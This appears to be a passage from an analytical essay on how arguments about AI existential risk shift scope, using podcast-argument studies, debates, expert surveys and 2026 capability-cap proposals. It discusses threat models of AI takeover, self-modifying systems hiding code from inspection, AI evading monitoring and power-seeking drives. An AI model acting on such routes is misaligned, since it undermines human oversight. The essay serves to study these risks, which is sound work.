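The map has its own scope problem, which its creators acknowledge, because it mostly treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as a single quantity. They give the example of a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9%. That rise might continue a smooth trend even as the model goes from planning a day ahead to planning a year ahead, and so from writing news articles to running companies. Smooth progress on tests then wouldn't show that usefulness also grows smoothly, but someone could infer this without noticing, because the map has only one line for both.

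These maps show what careful people think the argument needs. They say little about what people leave out when they argue aloud.

### Hundreds of hours of conversation

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. The podcast's guests include many of the best-known people on both sides of the AI debate.

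Language models did most of the analysis. DeepSeek and Claude each summarised what a guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, and GPT-4.1 compared both summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The models then turned each summary into chains of reasoning, each made up of a conclusion, its premises and the links between them. Two models again worked separately, with GPT-4.1 making the final decision. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and as either explicit or implicit. An implicit premise is one the guest never stated but must have relied on for the argument to be coherent.

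This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 106 of those as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working out the arguments in 30 summaries themselves and then examining the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. After changes to the system, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation in June 2026, and neither found anything invented. That is a good result, but the second check used the same 30 summaries as the first, so it wasn't a fresh test. The students also worked from summaries, so they couldn't tell whether a guest had stated a premise that the summary left out.

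### Where the two sides part

Koçak and colleagues next compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. That gave 87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing those in which both conclusions came from the same person. Most of the people in these pairs never debated each other. The models classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together. The figure was 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for conclusions about AI and human relationships.

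For each real conflict, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the root were settled. The table gives the average share of root disagreements that were about each type of premise. The expected share is what that share would be if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
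|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 5.5% |

So optimists and pessimists disagree much less about present facts than the number of facts in their arguments suggests. They disagree more about what will happen and what causes what. The thousands of pairs make the result look more certain than it is, because they all come from 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and every difference except the one for definitions remained.

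The 82% figure is less secure. Koçak and colleagues tuned the first comparison to miss as few conflicts as possible, which probably lets in some false ones. The figure also depends on what counts as optimism. Eight guests made one of the most common "optimistic" arguments about existential risk, that the danger comes from people misusing AI and not from AI acting by itself. So a guest who is very worried about misuse can count as an optimist.

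### The premises nobody states

In 76% of cases, the argument for a conclusion had at least one unstated premise. This figure covers all 1,943 conclusions, including those about jobs and relationships. How often guests left a premise unstated varied a great deal by type:

| Type of premise | Share left unstated |
|---|---|
| Value judgement | 42.5% |
| Definition | 39.7% |
| Causal | 32.3% |
| Fact | 9.1% |
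| Forecast | 4.9% |

This matters for scope shifts because a bridging premise is often a causal claim, such as "AI can become catastrophic only by improving itself" or "gains in AI research spread to other abilities." Guests nearly always state their facts and forecasts, but they leave out about a third of the causal claims that connect them to a conclusion. Causal claims are also the largest source of root disagreements about existential risk. A listener can therefore hear a trend and a prediction but have to guess the causal claim that the other side disputes.

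The 76% figure is not a rate of scope shifts, because many unstated premises don't change an argument's scope. For example, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, the one premise the models had to supply was that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.

The method could also miss real shifts. Because the models treat each guest as coherent, they may repair a faulty argument by adding the premise it needs, which makes it look like any other argument with an unstated premise. They may also sometimes fail to detect a missing premise. When two guests are talking about different dangers, the models are supposed to set the pair aside as not a real disagreement. That is sensible for studying disagreement, but in some of the 1,656 pairs they set aside, one person may be answering a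 claim about one route with a claim about another.

No published study appears to have coded scope shifts directly. Koçak and colleagues have released their chains and code, so somebody could do it with fairly little work. Coders would label the scope of each premise and conclusion, remove the premises that the models supplied, and mark the arguments whose conclusions no longer follow. They would then have to check the recordings, in case the speaker had stated the missing premise and the summary had left it out.

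### Which routes the guests talk about

The models also grouped the arguments by mechanism. Among the pessimistic arguments, the most common mechanism was a superintelligence with bad goals, which appeared in 14 chains of reasoning. Technology in general advancing beyond human control appeared in 11, self-improving or self-replicating AI escaping control in 10, rapid AI progress outpacing safety work in 9, and networks of AI systems that nobody can predict in 2.

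Self-improvement accounts for about 9% of the total count of 115 across all the pessimistic mechanisms. Optimists rarely attacked it either. The specific claim that bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion appears in only one chain, while the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence appears in ten. People on this podcast therefore argue about AI progress in general far more than about self-improvement. That may not be true elsewhere, and the guests spoke over eight years in which the technology changed enormously.

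Two of the common mechanisms look like scope shifts as Koçak and colleagues list them, one on each side:

- Optimists say that AI progress is narrow and gradual and that general intelligence may need major breakthroughs, so an existential catastrophe is "not imminent or credible". This needs the premise that a catastrophe requires superintelligence. A distant danger can also be a credible one.
- Pessimists say that capabilities are advancing quickly while safety work lags, so superhuman AI may arrive before adequate safeguards, which creates existential risk. This needs a premise about why such a system would turn its abilities against people, or why someone else would.

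Ten guests made the optimistic argument and nine made the pessimistic one. But each entry compresses several people's reasoning into a few lines, and some of those people may have stated the missing premise in conversation. The entries are good places to look for scope shifts, but they aren't confirmed cases.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeoff

Nobody has coded debates for scope shifts, so the judgments that follow are the author's own. They come from applying the three-part test to other people's reconstructions of positions and arguments, which can hide slips in the original wording.

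Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about *local* takeoff, in which a single AI project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises their positions alongside those of Paul Christiano and an imaginary sceptic:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
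| Economic growth with mature AI | Accelerates almost at once | Accelerates, after doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparably powerful AI systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement should either peter out or explode. This supports an explosion, but doesn't establish that it would be local, since AI progress could accelerate everywhere at once. To conclude that there would be a single winner, he also needs a premise about why rivals couldn't keep up. The leader might, for example, keep its discoveries secret, improve faster than others can copy it, or eliminate its rivals.

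Yudkowsky treated whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed as a separate question. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section comparing the two, and the MTAIR project took several of its considerations from that section. His position therefore passes the test, whether or not one accepts its premises. Christiano's column shows that the premises can be disputed, since he accepts the explosion but still expects many comparable systems.

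Hanson's position passes too, but people can easily misuse it. Because he rejects both the explosion and the single winner, those who think AI won't change much can mistake him for an ally. He expects an economy that doubles in weeks to months, whereas today's world economy takes roughly two decades. Someone who says "Hanson answered Yudkowsky, so AI progress will be manageable" is using an argument against one route to draw a conclusion about progress in general that Hanson himself would reject.

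The summary shows that the debate was narrower than its reputation suggests. Even if Hanson had won completely, it would still have been unclear whether growth that fast, spread over many AI systems, would leave people in control. The summary doesn't settle whether either man changed the scope of his argument during the debate.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023 the Munk Debates in Toronto hosted a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion.

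A single serious route to catastrophe would make the motion true, even though it sounds like a claim about AI progress as a whole. Speakers in favour could therefore argue from one route, adding only the uncontroversial premise that it runs through AI research. Speakers against had to rebut every serious route or attack a step that all the routes share, so refuting self-improvement alone would not have been enough.

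The wording also limits what the motion's supporters can conclude. If one route is dangerous, it doesn't follow that all AI research is, or that AI progress in general should stop. To get from the motion to a halt on all AI research, a voter would need another premise, for instance that nobody can separate the dangerous research from the rest.

#### Mitchell and LeCun after the debate

Both opponents later made arguments that can be compared with the motion. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Mitchell calls it "very unlikely and speculative" that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity. She doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. This reason and her conclusion both concern AI that escapes control, so the scope doesn't shift, although her premise is heavily disputed. However,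 the argument would not fully answer the Munk motion because it leaves out misuse.

LeCun's argument on Fridman's podcast covers more ground. Koçak and colleagues extract the conclusion that catastrophic risks from AI "are overstated and manageable", with rogue superintelligence, biological weapons and AI-driven persuasion as examples. He gives reasons for each:

- Superintelligence will arrive gradually, so developers can add safeguards at each stage. People have little reason to build in a desire to dominate, and well-behaved AI systems can be used against any that go rogue.
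- A language model gives little help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer, and building them takes practical expertise that it can't provide.
- Personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages, much as spam filters block junk mail.

LeCun's three examples leave out some dangers, including Christiano's scenario, in which people gradually lose their influence while the official figures improve. But LeCun also states a general premise, that new technologies have given rise to countermeasures throughout history. This premise is broad enough to connect the examples to the conclusion, so the argument as a whole passes the test. Opponents know which claim to attack, and the obvious reply is that past countermeasures often came after people had suffered some harm and learned from it.

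The part about weapons does contain a scope shift. LeCun argues for a claim about language models but draws a conclusion about AI in general. That conclusion also requires the premise that other kinds of AI don't help much, which the extracted argument doesn't include. The chemical weapons experiment mentioned earlier used a system for designing medicines, not a chatbot. LeCun also says that even governments avoid biological weapons, because it is hard to protect their own populations from them and international agreements ban them. That is a reason to expect restraint from governments, but not from a terrorist group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

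#### Yampolskiy's reply

Koçak and colleagues set LeCun's argument against Yampolskiy's. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. He argues that checking can approach certainty but never reach it, and that a system that rewrites itself could store some of its code where nobody can inspect it.

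Self-modification strengthens Yampolskiy's argument but isn't its only support. Without it, he would lose his point about hidden code but could still make his point about bugs. His argument passes the test because its conclusion, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, is about as broad as its premises.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't make catastrophe probable. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever, and most people still cross bridges. To show that catastrophe is probable, he would need to show that failures are likely and that at least one of them would be fatal. His premise that an existential disaster allows no second chance is about how bad a failure would be, not how probable it is. A listener who takes the argument as proof that AI will destroy humanity has added a claim about probability that the argument doesn't contain.

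The models classified LeCun and Yampolskiy as a real conflict, and the two do contradict each other on several points, such as whether safeguards can keep up with a system that modifies itself. But their conclusions are mostly compatible, since one person could believe both that AI's catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable for now and that no one can guarantee safety forever. If other pairs are similar, fewer than 82% are direct contradictions, and more of the disagreement comes from people defending claims of different scope.

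## What expert surveys ask and what the answers cover

Two podcast guests can disagree for an hour without noticing that their claims differ in scope. Surveys should reduce this problem because all respondents answer the same question, and its wording determines which outcomes, causes and dates count. Confusion tends to arise when people quote the answer without the question.

The most familiar expert survey dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Its forecasts are now out of date. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, and AI did so in about three. The questions about catastrophe still deserve a close reading because people keep quoting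 the answers and later researchers have reused the wording.

Nearly everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person also answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
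| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

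### A narrower event with a higher number

A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. The event in the last row is therefore a special case of the event in the second row and can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The 2022 edition had the same reversal, with medians of 5% and 10%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests that the reversal could be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the habit of judging probability by resemblance, which also produces the conjunction fallacy.

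No respondent contradicted themselves, because none saw both questions. But random assignment means that two groups of several hundred people should hold much the same opinions, and the published figures allow a rough check on whether chance explains the difference in their answers. In 2022, with only 149 and 162 answers, the means differed by 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so chance was a reasonable explanation. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points and the standard error about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

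The medians also make the gap look bigger than it is. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median jumps to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. In one group 51% did so and in the other 47%, so a difference of about four percentage points was enough to separate a median of 10% from one of 5%.

Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some people may also have misread the question as "if humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", which would justify a higher probability. The data can't separate these explanations. Adding a time limit, which narrows the event without suggesting how it would happen, lowered the mean, as it should, from 16.2% to 14.4%, though that difference could easily be chance.

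The mean in the first row is only 9%, even though the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Differences between groups of respondents don't explain this, because almost everyone who answered that question also answered one of the other three. A respondent could defend the low estimate if they expected the catastrophe to come from weaker AI, or didn't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. The question's format is a likelier reason. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and support theory predicts that listing the alternatives to a disaster will lower its estimated probability.

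Wording affected the forecasts of general progress even more. The surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. Machines that are better at every task should be better at every job, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it, but part of the reason may be that respondents were told to assume science would continue without major disruption only when asked about tasks.

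Subtracting one row of the table from another therefore wouldn't show how much of the danger comes from loss of control. Inferring a minimum is safer. In *FAQ*, a page about the survey's methods, Grace (2025) argues that if the median is 5% within a century, researchers presumably put the chance at any time at 5% or more. The reasoning is sound, but applied to the last row it implies at least 10% for AI catastrophes of every kind, and the people asked directly about those gave 5%. Grace sensibly claims only "at least 5%".

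### Whether the respondents had a route in mind

The first three questions in the table don't mention any particular route to danger. The fourth mentions loss of control, which could result from a swarm, a self-improving system or a gradual handover of power. None of the four mentions self-improvement.

Grace and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion separately. About 300 people read an argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. The question covered the speed of technology in general and left out control, so this answer and the 5% do not together show that researchers fear an explosion will kill us.

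Other answers suggest that respondents worried about many routes to danger. Asked about eleven scenarios, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said this about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Respondents also rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The trait that Carlsmith's argument depends on, "take actions to attain power", was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

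Many respondents may have had no particular route in mind. Among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence for Grace's point that people already worried about AI didn't produce the headline result. But an estimate from someone who has discussed the topic a few times at most is probably a general impression rather than a sum of the risks from particular routes.

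Grace also concedes that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents were imagining. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, and "extinction" might make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. It would help a lot to also ask respondents what their estimate would be if they learned that AI could not improve itself. If someone's estimate barely changed, they weren't relying on self-improvement as a route to danger.

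Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results don't appear to be public, and Grace was still describing them as "coming soon" in October 2025. That month, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' paper on the earlier surveys. A citation dated 2025 may therefore refer to opinions from 2023, before most of the progress that this debate is now about.

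### How the scope gets lost

Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% is the median answer to the questions that don't specify a cause. The median for loss of control was 10%, so Gizmodo attached the 5% to a narrower risk and understated the estimate for it. Its wording also omits disempowerment, which the questions covered along with extinction.

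*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) drops it too, giving the mean of 14.4% as "extinction risk within 100 years". The paper does keep the time limit and say that the figure is a mean. This matters because a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean to almost three times the median.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as extinction. The two ends of that range come from different questions, but readers will probably take it for a margin of error around one answer. The original paper's 2024 abstract contributes to this confusion by giving the same range without explaining it. The journal version adds "depending on how we asked".

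A summary of a survey result can state the condition attached to it in a few extra words. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome and adds that this was "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks". The paper includes this condition even though omitting it could have made its case for halting the race to superintelligence seem stronger.

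The writer Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, complains that Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari all repeated a similar claim, that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. The claim resembles a 2022 result, a 10% median for loss of control, which is based on 162 answers. But those 162 people estimated the chance of something broader than AI "killing everyone". This is a better objection than the small number of answers, because a random subset gives an imprecise figure but not a biased one. The people who reply to such surveys may also not be typical. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, thought that they might be more junior, or keener to have their voices heard.

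Individual estimates raise the same difficulty when people list them together. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for human extinction and notes that it came without a time limit. Klainerman also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70%, but within three years and assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't tell from these numbers which of the two is more worried. Williams might give a much lower figure if he expected regulation, and Irving might think that most of the danger lies decades away.

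### When the interviewer names the route

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) took the opposite approach from Grace's and asked about one route in depth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

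Field and colleagues defined this automation as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which is close to the assisted sense of recursive self-improvement. They defined an intelligence explosion separately, as growth that eventually sustains itself without people, so the 20 respondents didn't necessarily expect one.

All but two participants were comfortable discussing an explosion, "or at least speculating" about one, as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research; the other two disliked the term. Being willing to discuss an explosion doesn't mean predicting one, though, and 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Since 20 participants ranked automated AI research among the worst risks, at least 11 must have both given it that ranking and voiced such doubts.

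The other counts may explain this. In 18 transcripts the participant described automated research as amplifying other AI risks ("It just speeds up other threat models," one said), and in 17 the participant feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Both worries can hold without an intelligence explosion. A sceptic who cites the 16 doubters as evidence that researchers aren't worried therefore changes the scope of the finding, as does a campaigner who cites the 20 as evidence that researchers expect an explosion.

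Routes to catastrophe are harder to list separately when one makes others more likely. If automated research increases the risk of misuse or loss of control, for example, giving it its own probability and adding that to the others would count some catastrophes twice.

#### Who the 25 were

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for critics as well as believers and asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them, but most of the sample had already worked on this route or thought about it. The interviewers brought up the scenario *AI 2027*, feedback loops and the intelligence explosion before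 they asked how worried people were. So we can't infer from the 20 out of 25 how many researchers would have named automated research without a prompt, and Field and colleagues don't claim to have measured a consensus.

The proportion also depends on the mix of employers. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a company researcher who thought the change would be "much more gradual" than people imagine.

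The split between the companies and academics doesn't show which side is right, because their incentives push in opposite directions. Company staff see the newest systems first, but participants pointed out that believers in rapid progress leave universities to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

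The counts are somewhat uncertain because Severin Field developed the categories alone, an AI model sorted the answers for the charts, and nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 participants expected that companies would increasingly reserve such systems for internal or government use, while the body of the paper says that half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep them internal.

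### Agreeing about danger without agreeing on a route

Before the interviews, Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who were about 10% of those he emailed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Agreeing with such a broad statement commits a person to very little. 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements.

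Their written comments show how different their ideas of the danger were. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one person said it was the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms", such as growing inequality and fake news. Another was more worried about "evil corporations", and a third complained that people assume the warnings are only about large language models. All three could still have agreed with the broad statement.

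Field's main finding is that the experts' beliefs fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a *controllable tool* tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an *uncontrollable agent* expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The disagreement concerns AI that acts against its users' wishes. None of the survey's nine statements was about misuse, although a fully controllable tool would suit someone planning an attack.

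Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The body of the paper instead reports that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI. Many of the experts therefore accept a central step in the argument about power-seeking without knowing what safety researchers call it, so asking whether they know the term is a poor way to find out who has that route to danger in mind.

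The link between familiarity and worry is also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, rather than the reverse. Field tested this more directly by giving each participant one of four texts at random, including a vivid near-future scenario and a news article that doesn't discuss existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. But only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed anything except a large effect.

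In a 2022 tournament, 88 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran an *adversarial collaboration*, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree, with 22 people in April and May 2023. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other.

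The two groups were much closer on a broader question. When the outcome could also be a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the period was the next thousand years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' estimate was 250 times the 0.12% they gave on the narrower question. The institute changed the outcomes and the time limit together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Quoting only the 0.12% makes these sceptics sound far less worried about AI than they were. Neither question specified a route to these outcomes, so the numbers can't show whether the two groups feared the same things.

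### An audience that had just heard one route

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to Soares and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 61% of respondents chose the same band both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

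The question used the broad 2023 wording, about future AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment, but told respondents to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This condition rules out one of the main ways people might avoid a catastrophe. Someone might put the risk at 70% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and consider the two equally likely. Their overall estimate would be 40%, but their answer to the Harvard question should be 70%. Kestin and Soares give the condition as one reason their figures are so much higher than the researchers' 5%. Another is that people who go to a talk with that title are unlikely to be typical.

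Like the 2023 original, the question doesn't specify a route. But the audience had just spent an hour on one argument, about uncontrollable superintelligence, and most of them probably had it in mind when they answered the second time. The effect depended on how new the argument was to the listener. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though ten people are too few to prove much.

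The higher estimates, like those of the doctors who saw a longer list of diagnoses, may reflect a danger people had overlooked, or just the effect of hearing it spelled out. Social pressure could also have contributed, since people gave their second answers just after listening to the author. To learn whether opinions shifted about AI in general or only about superintelligence, the researchers would need to give a second audience an equally good talk about misuse and then ask the same question.

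## Rules against one mechanism and rules against capability in general

A rule about AI may differ in scope from the danger used to justify it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, and said the whole industry needed to slow down. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), his reason was that companies needed more time to put safeguards in place. This premise connects one route to danger with a remedy covering all frontier development. A critic could still ask why a narrower measure, such as monitoring the messages agents send each other, wouldn't be enough.

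The proposals of late 2026 restrict three different things: how capable AI becomes, how fast it improves, and particular processes such as self-improvement.

### A cap on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits together and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman cite an equally broad danger, writing that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

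The scope narrows when they suggest *perplexity* as the measure, since it measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its *loss* is the average of −log p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is about the same uncertainty as a coin toss at every token.

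OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he recommends it as a benchmark for general intelligence "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A cap on perplexity would therefore apply whether people or AI systems had found the improvements.

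But it would not apply equally to every kind of improvement, because pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, lists this as the first of three drawbacks. The table gives scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

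| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | (baseline) | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would probably miss some subtler ones.

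The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the cap could encourage the kind of training that makes loss of control more likely.

A rule justified by capability in general would thus restrict mainly one way of increasing it. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They think it could then most likely build smarter AI despite the cap, but they still support the cap as a first standard that people could extend.

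Pachocki had already proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and listed the neglect of later training among the problems with his idea. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan also wants to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two concern particular routes to danger, which fits Kaplan's stated aim of avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Altman and Brockman want to cap capability however it arises, so a measure that suits one company's purpose may not suit the other's.

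Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 280, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, and the second model wrongly looks much closer to the limit. Testing every model on the same text and dividing its total loss by the number of characters would solve this.

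Enforcement is a bigger gap. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Three years earlier, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman's new promise to forgo superintelligence if it would make humanity lose control doesn't bind anyone who refuses to make the same promise.

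Still, perplexity may be a better measure than the older one, computing power. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from bigger pretraining runs. That worry was justified, though his suggestion that pretraining might be hitting a wall now looks wrong, since OpenAI's loss has improved remarkably fast over the past year. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that started at 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and a cap on perplexity would at least register those gains.

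### A limit on speed

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

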